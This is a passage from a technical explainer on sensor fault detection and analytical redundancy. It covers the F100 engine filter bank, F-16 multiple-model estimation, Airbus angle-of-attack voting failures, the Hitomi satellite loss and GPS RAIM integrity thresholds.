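Here r_ij is filter i's residual for sensor j, and σ_j is that sensor's enlarged standard deviation. Dividing by σ_j puts speeds, pressures and temperatures on a common scale. After smoothing these sums over about a tenth of a second, the algorithm subtracted each from the sum for the filter with all five sensors:

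LR_i = WSSR_0 - WSSR_i

Suppose a fan-speed error gives the full filter scaled residuals of 1.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so that its sum of squares is 1.59. If the filter without fan speed has four residuals of 0.1, its sum is 0.04 and the difference is 1.55. A filter that leaves out a healthy sensor still uses the faulty one, so its sum stays large and the difference is small. The algorithm took the largest of the five differences and declared the corresponding sensor failed if that difference exceeded a threshold. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference LR_i is a log-likelihood ratio, apart from a constant factor, and measures how much better a failure of sensor i fits the data than no failure does.

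After a soft failure, the algorithm set the failed sensor's residual to zero in every filter. One filter had never used that sensor, and the algorithm copied its state into all the others because the bad readings had already pulled their estimates away from the truth. The controller then used the estimate in place of the failed sensor's reading. If the reading came back close to the estimate and stayed there for ten updates (0.4 seconds), the algorithm put the sensor back into use.

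### A threshold that rises during transients

The engineers first calculated a fixed threshold from the noise statistics and then raised it to allow for model error. Merrill, DeLaat and Bruton (1987), in *Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures*, found that this allowance depended mostly on transients, the seconds when the engine speeds up or slows down. In their simulation, the estimate of nozzle pressure was never more than about 5 percent off in steady operation, but the error reached 19 percent during a rapid change of power. A threshold high enough for transients was far too high for the rest of the flight.

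They replaced it with a threshold that changes with time:

T(t) = T_s(1 + E(t)), 2 dE/dt + E = M

T_s is the threshold for steady operation. M is 4.5 while a signal in the controller indicates a transient and zero otherwise. The 2 is a time constant in seconds. In a long transient, the threshold rises toward 5.5 times T_s. Two seconds after the transient ends, it is still about 2.7 times T_s, and after six seconds it is about 1.2 times T_s.

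This allowed the engineers to cut the steady threshold by about 80 percent. At full expansion, the threshold rises to 5.5 times its steady value, which is roughly the old fixed value, so they gained sensitivity in steady flight and lost almost none elsewhere. A small failure that begins during a transient can still go unnoticed until the threshold comes down. LR_i is built from squared residuals, so a threshold 5.5 times as high requires an error about 2.3 times as large. For fan speed, the smallest detectable error rises from 350 rpm to about 820 rpm, which is above the 600 rpm of the hard test. The six extra filters therefore add little for that sensor during a long transient.

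In the engine tests, raising the threshold sometimes reduced sensitivity more than this rule suggests. *Full-scale Engine Demonstration of an Advanced Sensor Failure Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation* (Merrill, DeLaat and colleagues, 1987) describes tests at about half power with the threshold deliberately doubled. With the normal threshold, the algorithm had detected fan-speed errors of 300 rpm in simulation, and the rule predicts about 420 rpm after doubling. On the engine, it detected no fan-speed errors below 600 rpm. The smallest detectable error in burner pressure was 30 psi, compared with 12.5 psi in the simulation.

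The simulation also included errors that the engineers hadn't modeled. A 10 percent error in the fuel-flow actuator or its sensor caused no false alarms. In the worst case, it would have raised the smallest detectable error in compressor speed by about 50 percent.

### The full-scale engine test

The engineers then ran a full-size F100 in a chamber at Lewis that reproduces the air pressure and temperature of flight. They tested detection at eleven subsonic and supersonic operating points. A computer-controlled unit imitated failures by adding voltages to the signals of healthy sensors. The table shows results for full power without the afterburner at 10,000 feet and Mach 0.6.

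| Sensor | Hard-failure threshold | Smallest sudden error detected, simulation | Smallest sudden error detected, engine | Slowest drift detected in about 5 s, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | 600 rpm | 350 rpm | 350 rpm | 125 rpm/s |
| Compressor speed | 800 rpm | 350 rpm | 350 rpm | 125 rpm/s |
| Burner pressure | 60 psi | 12.5 psi | 14 psi | 2.5 psi/s |
| Nozzle pressure | 10 psi | 3 psi | 3 psi | 0.6 psi/s |
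| Turbine inlet temperature | 500 °F | 150 °F | 200 °F | 100 °F/s |

The close agreement between simulation and engine is partly due to the procedure. To save running time, the engineers started with the failure size the simulation had predicted and increased it only if the algorithm missed the failure. If the algorithm detected the failure on the first attempt, they recorded that size as the minimum. The test could therefore show that the predictions were too optimistic, but rarely that they were too pessimistic.

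The algorithm detected these sudden errors in less than a tenth of a second, but drifts in some sensors had to grow larger before it detected them. After five seconds, the nozzle-pressure drift in the table reaches 3 psi, the same as the smallest detectable sudden error. The fan-speed drift reaches 625 rpm and the temperature drift 500 °F, around twice the smallest detectable sudden errors for those sensors. A filter can follow a slow drift, just as the observer of the heated vessel absorbed most of its thermometer's bias. The engineers knowingly made temperature drifts harder to detect by adding a term that slowly removes any steady difference between estimate and reading, because the controller needed an exact temperature to protect the turbine.

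In this first series, the hard test detected every inserted failure and raised no false alarms. About 13 seconds into an experiment on the nozzle-pressure sensor, the soft test also flagged a temperature-sensor failure that nobody had planned, and the recorded signal does show a brief disturbance. The engineers suspected an amplifier, and the disturbance didn't recur after they replaced it. Merrill counts this as a real failure but notes that there was no conclusive proof.

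The algorithm also handled several failures in a row. In one sequence, the fan-speed, compressor-speed, burner-pressure and nozzle-pressure sensors failed in that order, a few seconds apart. The algorithm identified all four failures in the right order, although by the later stages the thrust had usually changed by close to the critical 10 percent. It also identified a simultaneous failure of both pressure sensors, although it wasn't designed to.

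In the last experiments, the engineers failed all five sensors and then moved the throttle. Using only the model, the commands and the inlet conditions, the controller took the engine smoothly from near idle to about three quarters of full power, and in a second test to full power. This is good evidence that the model was accurate for that engine. But with all five sensors replaced, every residual is zero by construction, so the algorithm could not have detected a later change in the engine. Each replaced sensor leaves one fewer measurement for detecting errors in the model.

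### From a bank of filters to a set of probabilities

Engineers call a group of filters like the F100's an observer bank. Leaving out one sensor at a time gives each observer as much information as possible, but if two sensors fail at once, every observer receives at least one bad signal. The F100 algorithm presumably handled its double failure by removing one sensor and then finding the other. An engineer can instead give each observer just one sensor. A failed sensor then spoils only its own observer's estimate, so several simultaneous failures can be told apart as long as enough of the other estimates agree. This works only if each sensor alone is enough to reconstruct the state, and it leaves little freedom to cancel disturbances. (When designers deliberately choose which residuals should react to which faults, they speak of structured residuals.)

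The filters in a bank can also use different models of the system. For the heated vessel, one filter could use the coefficient 0.9, another could use 0.8 to represent damaged insulation, and a third could assume a dead heater. This method, called multiple-model estimation, applies to changes in the dynamics as well as to sensor failures. Merrill traces its use on engines to simulations by de Silva and Wells in the late 1970s, and says its main difficulty is that every type of failure needs a separate Kalman filter.

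In multiple-model estimation, each model i has a probability p_i, which the algorithm updates by Bayes' rule at every step:

p_i(k) = L_i(k)p_i(k-1) / Σ_j L_j(k)p_j(k-1)

L_i(k) is the likelihood, the probability density of the new measurement if model i is right. For a single residual with standard deviation σ_i, it is

L_i = exp(-r_i²/2σ_i²) / (σ_i√(2π))

Suppose two models start equally probable, both have unit variance, and their residuals stay at 0.2 and 2. Each new sample multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by exp((2² - 0.2²)/2) = exp(1.98), or about 7. After three samples the odds are exp(5.94), or about 380 to 1, which gives the first model a probability of 99.7 percent.

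The F100 algorithm compared squared residuals as the Bayesian update does, but it didn't accumulate the differences beyond a short smoothing, so a small, lasting difference between two filters stayed below the threshold. The Bayesian update adds that difference again at every step, which makes small failures easier to detect but also lets small model errors add up.

### The F-16 simulation

In *An MMAE Failure Detection System for the F-16*, Eide and Maybeck (1996) tested the Bayesian method on a detailed nonlinear simulation of the F-16. Their bank of 13 Kalman filters had one for a healthy aircraft, five for failed control-surface actuators and seven for failed sensors. All 13 used simplified linear models for flight at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.4.

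They made three practical changes to the textbook method. They kept every model's probability at or above 0.001, because under Bayes' rule a probability that reaches zero stays there, even if the failure the model describes happens later. They also dropped the factor in front of the exponential, which had biased the result toward sensor failures. Finally, they kept the control surfaces moving constantly, too slightly for the pilot to notice, because in calm, level flight a dead actuator may otherwise make no visible difference, like the lamp switch that is stuck closed while the lamp is lit.

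With the original settings, the bank produced too many false alarms and missed too many failures, because the simplified models left out much of the aircraft's behavior. Eide and Maybeck then added pseudonoise, fictitious noise in a filter's equations that makes larger residuals count as normal. After three rounds of adjustment, the bank identified all 12 single failures without false alarms, in ten runs of each. The adjustments slowed detection in some channels, and Eide and Maybeck warn that too much pseudonoise leads to missed failures.

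Twelve possible failures make 66 possible pairs, too many to run a filter for each. After the bank identified a first failure, the algorithm therefore loaded a new set of filters that combined this failure with each of the others. It could then identify most second failures, but it could not detect a rudder failure after the yaw-rate sensor had failed. It also could not detect a yaw-rate sensor failure after the rudder had failed, because the aircraft no longer yawed enough to reveal it.

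The filters also performed acceptably only while the healthy aircraft stayed near the chosen flight condition, within a region of about 0.03 Mach by 3,000 feet. Outside that region, the main problem was false alarms. Eide and Maybeck had expected missed failures at low speed, where the small surface movements have less effect, but they found false alarms there too. They concluded that the filters' models would have to vary with the flight condition, as the F100's did.

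### When the right model is missing

A general weakness of the method is that Bayes' rule is valid only if one of the models in the bank is right. None of the 13 models describes a healthy F-16 at a different speed, but their probabilities must still add up to one, so the probability goes to whichever model fits least badly.

Suppose two models are both wrong but start out equally likely. Each predicts residuals with zero mean and unit variance, but their actual residuals stay at 3 and 3.1. Under a correct model, a residual at least 3 in magnitude should occur about once in 370 samples, so a long run of them rules out both models. But each sample multiplies the odds in favor of the first by exp((3.1² - 3²)/2), or about 1.36. After 30 samples the odds are about 9,400 to 1, and the first model has a probability of 99.99 percent. The division in Bayes' rule cancels any factor the models share,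 so a poor fit common to all of them doesn't lower their probabilities.

One remedy is to check whether the most probable model fits the data, regardless of how well the other models fit. Its squared residuals should average about 1, but here they average at least 9. The chi-square distribution gives the threshold for such a test. Pseudonoise weakens this check. Eide and Maybeck found that, in their adjusted filters, the correct filter's residuals were often not random in the way the theory requires, and their size was no longer a useful test. For sensor failures, checking whether the affected sensor's residual averaged zero still worked.

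An engineer can also add a catch-all model whose predictions are less precise, so that large errors count less against it. For example, it could describe the first filter's residual as normal with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. A residual of 0.2 then favors the specific model by about 5 to 1, while a residual of 3 favors the catch-all by about 15 to 1. If the catch-all becomes the most probable model, the engineer can conclude that none of the specific models holds, which is dynamics invalidation without isolation. The engineer chooses the standard deviation of 5 by judgment, and like a threshold, it determines how much error a model can have before the engineer rejects it.

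Adding more specific models can also help, although each needs its own filter and neighboring models become harder to tell apart. A more flexible approach is to adjust the model continuously. Merrill describes a program called ARTERI, in which a tracking module adjusted the engine model to match the real engine. In simulation, ARTERI distinguished sensor failures from actuator failures, but nobody had yet tried it on a real engine.

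None of these checks helps if a wrong model fits the data well. In the heated vessel, a thermometer that reads five degrees low can give the same settled readings as damaged insulation. If the bank contains a model for the insulation but none for the thermometer, the insulation model's residuals are zero, its probability goes to one, and a catch-all model would get a lower probability. If the thermometer's bias is constant, a change in the heating reveals the mistake.

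### What went into production

Pratt & Whitney's PW2037, a turbofan for the Boeing 757, was the first production engine to use analytical redundancy, but it had no bank of filters. It has two each of seven kinds of sensor. Its digital control compares the readings in each pair and checks that each reading is within its range and doesn't change impossibly fast. For the two shaft speeds and two pressures, the control also calculates an estimate from another measurement. When the two sensors in a pair disagree, it uses the estimate to choose which one to keep, much as on the F-8.

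These estimates come from simple formulas without dynamics. The control calculates the compressor shaft speed and both pressures from the fan shaft speed, and the fan shaft speed from the compressor shaft speed. Merrill considers such formulas easy to understand and change but less accurate than a dynamic model. The F100 algorithm needed a far more detailed model, and three processors working in parallel to finish its calculations every 40 milliseconds.

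Flights of an F-15 with a similar control showed the limits of simple formulas. In one series, the control raised no false alarms and handled two real sensor failures without using an estimate. In later flights, engineers deliberately inserted large failures, and the control detected most of them but missed one that imitated a broken line to the burner-pressure sensor. The PW2037 relies on its estimates alone only when both sensors of a pair have failed. If it loses both fan-speed sensors, for example, the engine keeps running on a fan speed calculated from the other shaft.

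## Correct sensors rejected: two Airbus flights and the Hitomi satellite

The PW2037 has two sensors of each kind, so it needs a calculated value to choose between them when their readings differ. Airliner flight controls usually have three or more, and their computers vote. On two Airbus flights, in 2008 and 2014, two frozen sensors gave matching readings and the computers rejected the third, which was working. The Japanese satellite Hitomi had software that compared a sensor with a model instead of voting, and in 2016 it also rejected a correct sensor.

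### How three sensors vote

A flight computer that receives three measurements of the same quantity has to choose one value for the controls and decide whether any sensor has failed. *Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System* (Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri, 2013) describes the usual method, a weighted average in which the middle reading has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each. Simpler voting methods use only the middle reading, the median. The voter in *Soft Computing Applications in Aircraft Sensor Management and Flight Control Law Reconfiguration* (Oosterom, Babuška and Verbruggen, 2002) also limits how far the outer readings can pull the result away from the middle one.

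The computer uses a threshold and a confirmation time to decide whether a sensor has failed. In the scheme that Oosterom and colleagues describe, each sensor has a counter. At every sample, the counter goes up by two if the reading differs from the voted value by more than the threshold, and down by one if it doesn't. When the counter reaches a limit, the computer marks the sensor as failed and permanently stops using it, even if its readings later return to normal. With a limit of 100, 50 bad samples in a row are enough. An intermittent fault also eventually reaches the limit if more than a third of the samples are bad.

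When only two sensors remain, the computer averages their readings. If they disagree, it discards both, because it has no equations like the F-8's for identifying which one is wrong.

All of this assumes that the majority is right, which is a good assumption if sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that two fail in the same hour is then about 3 in 100 million. But suppose there is also a 1 in a million chance per hour that ice stops two sensors at once. That is a hundred times rarer than the failure of a particular sensor, yet it makes a wrong majority about 30 times more likely than the independent calculation suggests. Engineers call the failure of several sensors for the same reason a common-cause failure, and adding more sensors of the same design does little to prevent it.

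Suppose an aircraft's true angle of attack is 10 degrees, but two of its three sensors are stuck at 4 while the third correctly reads 10. The median is 4. The weighted sum is 5.5 at first and drops to 4 when the computer rejects the third sensor. Comparing each reading with the average of all three, as the Airbus A320 family does, also singles out the working sensor. The average is 6, so the stuck sensors are 2 degrees away from it and the working one is 4 degrees away. In general, if the stuck sensors read s and the working one reads α, their distances from the average are |α - s|/3 and 2|α - s|/3. The working sensor is always twice as far from the average, so it reaches the rejection threshold first.

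Oosterom and colleagues proposed soft voting, which gradually reduces a sensor's weight as its reading moves away from the nearest other reading. This avoids the abrupt change that occurs when the computer drops a sensor. The two frozen sensors would still outvote the working one, because their readings agree with each other and no other reading is close to the working sensor's.

### XL Airways flight 888T

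On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a check flight at the end of a lease crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The French investigation agency, BEA, published its findings in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), which the Flight Safety Foundation later summarized.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water, probably without properly taping over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the sensors, froze shortly after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, and held their vanes at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. These were normal angles for cruise, so the readings were roughly correct when the vanes stopped moving.

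The A320's computers normally prevent a stall by limiting the angle of attack. The crew wanted to see this protection work. They began at about 4,000 feet, while descending toward the airport, although Airbus's manual calls for at least 10,000 feet. The captain let the speed fall and pulled his stick all the way back. The true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors still read about 4 degrees, far below the limit, and the protection never came on. BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) describes the crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. The manual tells crews who check a system to plan for its possible failure.

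As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabilizer to its full nose-up position. At 99 knots, the third sensor triggered a stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, but the thrust and the stabilizer together kept pitching the nose up. The aircraft rolled so violently that its airspeed readings diverged. The computers classified the divergence as a failure of all three air data units and switched to a basic mode without automatic trim. The pilots received a message to trim by hand, but the captain didn't. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

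The working sensor could set off the warning because a warning doesn't have to follow the same rule as the controls. On the larger A330, for example, the stall warning in the backup modes uses the highest valid reading of the three, according to the ATSB, the Australian accident investigation bureau. With readings of 4, 4 and 10, this rule selects 10, the correct reading. One sensor stuck at a high angle can also cause a false warning, but a crew can recover from that more easily than from computers that push the nose down for no reason.

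### Lufthansa flight 1829

Six years later, on 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze, and its computers rejected the third, which was correct. In an interim report, the German investigators (BFU, 2015) give the recorded values of the frozen sensors as 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. A later examination of the sensors found no damage or contamination.

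The protection has two limits. If the pilot releases the stick, the computers fly the aircraft toward the lower one, and if the pilot pulls it fully back, they fly toward the upper one. Both limits fall as the Mach number rises, so a frozen reading of about 4.5 degrees was harmless early in the climb. By Mach 0.675, the limits had fallen to 4.2 and 5.8 degrees, and the frozen reading was above the lower one. The co-pilot, who had noticed something odd on the speed scale, disengaged the autopilot, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down.

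Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle until it reaches the target. Here the measured angle was frozen, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The dive also increased the Mach number, which lowered the limits further. If the target rises evenly with stick travel, about a fifth of full back stick would have raised it to 4.5 degrees at Mach 0.675. At Mach 0.79, the commander needed about two thirds to hold the aircraft level. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) warns that in the worst case even full back stick can't stop the descent. That fits a case where the upper limit has also dropped below the frozen reading. The A321 lost about 4,000 feet before the commander leveled off at 27,000.

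The A321's flight computers compare all three sensors, but they calculate with only the first two unless they have rejected one of them. The third sensor therefore had no influence on the protection even before the computers rejected it, about a minute after the autopilot was off, so the vote did not start the dive. If the A320 near Perpignan followed the same rule, its third sensor would also have had no influence on the protection from the start.

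The commander had seen the band that marks the protection limit climb unusually fast on his speed display, but the airspeed itself was correct and the handbook had no procedure for the situation. The maintenance display showed a fault message for the third sensor, the one that worked. Technicians on the ground suggested looking up the three angles and, if necessary, switching off the third air data unit. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it back on.

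The aircraft had automatically sent all three sensor readings to the technicians at 8:11. At 8:52, they sent a message that the first two sensors might be frozen. Seven minutes later, the crew switched off the second unit. The computers had already rejected the third, so they had only one left and changed to a backup mode without the protection. The commander no longer had to pull on the stick, and the autopilot worked again. Isolating the fault had taken 55 minutes. By luck, the permanent rejection of the healthy sensor had helped to switch off the protection.

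### What Airbus and the regulators changed

In December 2014, Airbus issued an emergency procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, and EASA, the European regulator, made it mandatory. EASA then ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors if they were types that performed less well in bad weather. One of the older types could stay in the standby position. Using different designs makes it less likely that one weakness stops all three sensors, but the two the computers use for their calculations are still alike.

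Airbus also changed the software. A 2016 rule from the US Department of Transportation required a version that was better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further version on about 1,250 American aircraft, at a cost of up to $8,225 each. EASA allowed airlines with suitable software and sensors to remove the emergency procedure from their manuals. However, FlightGlobal reported that the improved monitoring still missed some blockages on the A330, and Airbus had to upgrade it again.

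None of these rules explains how the new monitoring works. In an exchange on a pilots' forum, Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret (2023) discuss a check of each sensor's angle against the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. An anonymous post is weak evidence for what is in the Airbus software, but such a check would make physical sense. Lift obeys

nW = QSC(α)

where n is the load factor, W the weight, Q the dynamic pressure, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient. Below the stall, C is roughly proportional to the angle of attack, measured from the angle at which the wing gives no lift. If the aircraft flies 10 percent faster at the same weight and load factor, Q rises by 21 percent. Apart from effects of the Mach number, the angle must then fall by about 17 percent, for example from 6 degrees to 5. Two vanes that both stay at 6 violate the equation, however well they agree. A 5 percent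 error in the weight would shift the calculated angle by only 0.3 degrees, so the check can allow for it and still catch an error of a few degrees.

The check can't detect a frozen vane until the angle of attack changes. In a steady climb at constant indicated airspeed, Q hardly changes, and a vane that has just frozen still gives the right reading.

### Calculated signals as an extra opinion

The lift equation can also give the airspeed if the angle of attack and the weight are known. This is useful because ice can block the pressure probes that normally measure speed. Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026) lists a "Digital Back-Up Speed" among its optional improvements for airlines. But checking the speed against the angle and the angle against the speed counts as only one test, because both checks use the same equation. If the measurements don't satisfy it, either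 one could be wrong.

Calculated signals also help only if the computer uses them at the right time. Oosterom and colleagues added a "virtual sensor" to their voter to identify the faulty sensor when only two were left, and to monitor the last one. They tested the system with pilots in a flight simulator. On the Airbus flights, a virtual sensor that acted only when the last two sensors disagreed would never have acted, because the two frozen sensors agreed.

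Boeing's 737 MAX has only two angle-of-attack vanes. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a false reading from one vane caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. The redesigned function compares both vanes and shuts off if they disagree. European regulators also wanted a third source, and Boeing agreed to develop a system that calculates the angle of attack. The US Congress made this system compulsory in December 2022. Airlines must add it to existing MAX aircraft within three years after regulators certify the largest version, the 737-10.

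### Hitomi: the model overrules the sensor

The calculated value can also be the wrong one. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, explains how such an error led to the loss of an X-ray astronomy satellite five weeks after launch.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes and its orientation with a star tracker, a camera that recognizes patterns of stars. Gyroscopes have a small bias, so a Kalman filter estimated the bias from the star tracker's readings and the software subtracted it:

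calculated rotation = gyroscope reading - estimated bias

The software then added up the calculated rotation over time to predict the orientation. On 26 March 2016, the filter restarted with a high gain, which made its bias estimate swing widely. More star readings would normally have corrected the estimate within minutes, but the readings stopped too early. The software kept the bad estimate and calculated that the satellite was turning at 21.7 degrees per hour when it was not turning.

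At that rate, the error in the predicted orientation reaches one degree in less than three minutes. When the star tracker's readings returned, they differed from the prediction by more than a degree. This residual correctly indicated that something was wrong, but the designers had programmed the software to attribute such a large difference to a fault in the tracker. The software therefore excluded the one measurement that could have corrected the bias.

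Because of the wrong bias estimate, the satellite used its reaction wheels, spinning masses that control its orientation, to stop a rotation that didn't exist, and so began to turn. As the wheels approached their limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Engineers had uploaded wrong thruster settings some weeks earlier, and these made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and other parts broke off. The satellite would not have been destroyed without this separate mistake.

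### Common causes and model errors

The F-8 engineers found that comparing two sensors can't reveal an error they share, and that a model error can look like a sensor fault. In *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues calculated that comparing two altitude sensors would detect 99.95 percent of faults in their example. They assumed that the sensors fail independently, so the figure doesn't cover a blockage that gives both the same error.

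They also studied a model-based check, which compares the altitude sensor with a height calculated from airspeed and the angle of climb. This check is less independent than it looks, because the altitude and airspeed measurements both depend on the same static pressure port, much as the F-8's two Mach meters shared their pressure openings. The calculated height also drifts as noise adds up, so the engineers filtered out any constant difference between the two heights, which could hide small permanent faults.

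If three sensors read 4, 4 and 10 degrees, a calculated angle near 10 supports the third. Using the earlier figures, the third sensor fails alone with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and ice stops the other two together with a probability of 1 in a million. On the readings alone, the odds are 100 to 1 that the third sensor is at fault, so it is reasonable to outvote it. But if the third sensor is at fault, the model must also be wrong by the same 6 degrees. If the model is wrong in this way in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, the odds become 10 to 1 that the other two sensors are frozen. If it is wrong in 1 of every 10, the odds are still 10 to 1 that the third sensor is at fault. The calculated angle therefore reverses the vote only if the probability of such a model error, given that the third sensor has failed, is below 1 in 100.

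## Satellite navigation receivers: a threshold set from a required error rate

The last example used invented probabilities. For satellite navigation, aviation authorities prescribe the error probabilities, and engineers calculate the alarm threshold from them. The method is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a receiver checks whether the signals from different satellites agree. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch et al., 2012) dates RAIM's use in aircraft to the mid-1990s, and *Advanced RAIM* (Berz, 2026) calls it an essential component of most air transport operations today.

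### Four unknowns and some spare satellites

A receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light. Its own clock is inexact, and one microsecond of clock error adds 300 m to every distance. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, three coordinates and the clock error. The measured distance to satellite i is

ρ_i = |s_i - p| + c + ε_i

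where s_i is the satellite's position, which the satellite broadcasts, p is the receiver's position, c is the clock error in meters and ε_i is the measurement error. To make this equation linear, the receiver starts from an approximate position and calculates the distance it should have measured there. The difference between measurement and calculation is then

y_i = -e_i·δ + c + ε_i

Here δ is the correction to the approximate position and e_i is the unit vector pointing to the satellite. Moving a meter toward a satellite shortens the distance by a meter, while moving a meter sideways hardly changes it. The satellites are about 20,000 km away, so even if the approximate position is a kilometer off, the linear equation is wrong by only about 2 cm.

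Stacking the equations for n satellites gives y = Gx + ε, where x holds the four unknowns. With four satellites, one x normally fits the data exactly, whatever the errors. With more than four, the receiver chooses the least-squares solution

x̂ = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀWy

where W is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1/σ_i², and σ_i is the standard deviation of the error for satellite i. The residual is what this solution leaves unexplained, and the receiver condenses it into one number:

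r = y - Gx̂, q = Σ_i (r_i/σ_i)²

Suppose five satellites are evenly spaced around the sky at an elevation of 37 degrees, a sixth is directly overhead, and every σ_i is 5 m. The measured distance to one of the five is 50 m too long. Without noise, the least-squares position moves 25 m away from that satellite. The satellite's residual is only 20 m, because the solution has absorbed the rest of the error. The residuals of its two neighbors are -16.2 m, those of the two satellites opposite are 6.2 m, and the overhead satellite's is zero. The six residuals give q = 40.

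### The chi-square threshold

To decide whether 40 is too large, the engineer needs to know how q is distributed when all satellites are healthy. A combination of distances that cancels the four unknowns is a parity relation, like those on the F-8, and n satellites give n - 4 independent ones. The engineer can scale and combine these relations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. The sum of their squares is then q. If the errors are normally distributed, q follows the chi-square distribution with n - 4 degrees of freedom.

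With six satellites there are two such values, and a healthy system scatters them around zero in a round cloud. An alarm means that the point lies outside a circle of radius √T, where T is the threshold on q. The probability of that is

P = ∫ ρ exp(-ρ²/2) dρ from √T to infinity = exp(-T/2)

so T = -2 ln P. For a false-alarm probability of 0.00001 per test, the threshold is 23.0, and the 50 m error would normally set off an alarm.

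| Satellites | Degrees of freedom | Threshold for P = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | no test possible |
| 5 | 1 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 23.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 25.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 28.5 |

The threshold depends only on the number of satellites and the chosen probability. The satellites' positions in the sky affect how large an error can go undetected.

### From missed detections to a protection level

A distance error b moves the center of the cloud away from zero. q then follows the noncentral chi-square distribution, which has an additional parameter λ, the squared distance from zero to the new center. In the example,

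λ = 0.4b²/σ²

where the 0.4 comes from the geometry and is the share of the squared error that remains in the residuals. An error of 50 m gives λ = 40. Noise can still bring q below 23.0, and this happens about 5 percent of the time. To reduce missed detections to 1 in 1,000, λ has to be 61, a value that engineers find numerically. This corresponds to an error of 62 m in the measured distance and 31 m in the horizontal position.

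The 31 m is the horizontal protection level, a bound on the position error that could go unnoticed. For a general geometry, let h_i be the horizontal error that one meter of error in satellite i causes, and let s_i be the share corresponding to 0.4. If all satellites have the same σ, the protection level is

HPL = σ√λ × max_i (h_i/√s_i)

The satellite with the largest ratio determines the level, because its errors shift the position a lot but change the residual only a little. The formula leaves out ordinary random position error, about 4 m in each horizontal direction here, so a strict bound needs an added margin.

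Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* lists the inputs to the protection level formula as the error variance, the matrix of the linearized equations and the two allowed probabilities. The formula doesn't use the measured distances, so dispatchers can predict before a flight whether RAIM will be available. If the protection level is above the largest error the operation allows, the receiver can't rely on the test, even when the residual is zero.

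The number of satellites alone does not determine which errors a receiver can detect. In this geometry, a 20 m error in the measured distance to the overhead satellite shifts the calculated height by 50 m but leaves no residual, because a change in height and clock error together can reproduce the distance error exactly. The horizontal position stays correct, so the horizontal protection level is still 31 m, but there is no finite vertical protection level.

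### Finding the faulty satellite

To find the faulty satellite, a receiver can leave out each one in turn, much as the F100's filters left out one sensor at a time. This fails with five satellites because any four fit perfectly, so every choice looks equally good. With six, the remaining five give one check. In the example, leaving out the faulty satellite brings q to about zero, leaving out a neighbor brings it to 14, and leaving out one of the two satellites opposite the faulty one brings it to 36.

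The threshold for five satellites is 19.5, so the receiver would also accept the solution that leaves out a healthy neighbor. It can choose the solution with the smallest q, but with an error of 50 m, noise would make it exclude a neighbor instead about one time in 20. This rate falls to 1 in 1,000 only when the error reaches 84 m, compared with 62 m for detection alone. Yang and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Optimal Fault Detection and Exclusion Applied in GNSS Positioning* that formulas for the probability of a wrong exclusion existed, but engineers had no practical way to evaluate them in use. They proposed methods for doing so, based partly on the correlation between the tests for two satellites.

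Excluding a faulty satellite lets an aircraft keep navigating, but excluding the wrong one removes a healthy satellite and leaves the faulty one in use.

### The required error rates

To limit the risk to an aircraft on an approach without vertical guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allows a probability of at most 1 in 10 million per hour that the position is wrong by more than 556 m (0.3 nautical miles) without a warning within 10 seconds. An older American receiver standard, DO-208, requires RAIM to detect such errors with a probability of at least 0.999. *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS* (Copple, 2026) explains that the satellites and other monitoring must therefore keep dangerous errors to at most 1 in 10,000 hours.

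Copple, of the company GMV, checks GPS against this limit for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and sets the false-alarm probability at 0.00001. From April to June 2026, the largest horizontal error was under 8 m. This is reassuring about ordinary errors, but there is too little data to learn much about rare faults. At the permitted rate, Copple expects only 0.22 failures in 2,160 hours, so seeing none would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate 14 times the limit.

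The false-alarm rate per hour also depends on how quickly the errors change. Copple's integrity calculation assumes 3,600 independent measurements an hour. If the alarm test also had that many, a probability of 0.00001 would mean a false alarm every 28 hours. With 30 an hour, it would mean one every 3,300 hours. An engineer who is unsure of the number can cut the false-alarm probability by a factor of 120 by raising the threshold from 23.0 to 32.6, which increases the smallest reliably detected error only from 62 m to about 69 m. The increase is small because the threshold grows logarithmically as the allowed false-alarm probability falls.

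### Assumptions behind the numbers

RAIM uses a much better model than the F-8 engineers had. The matrix G contains only directions to satellites, which the receiver can calculate from their broadcast orbits, whereas the F-8 model relied on aerodynamic coefficients that might be off by half. Engineers have also recorded the errors of healthy satellites for years. The FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* (2023) covers GPS data from 2008 onward. The remaining assumption is that satellite faults are rare and affect one satellite at a time.

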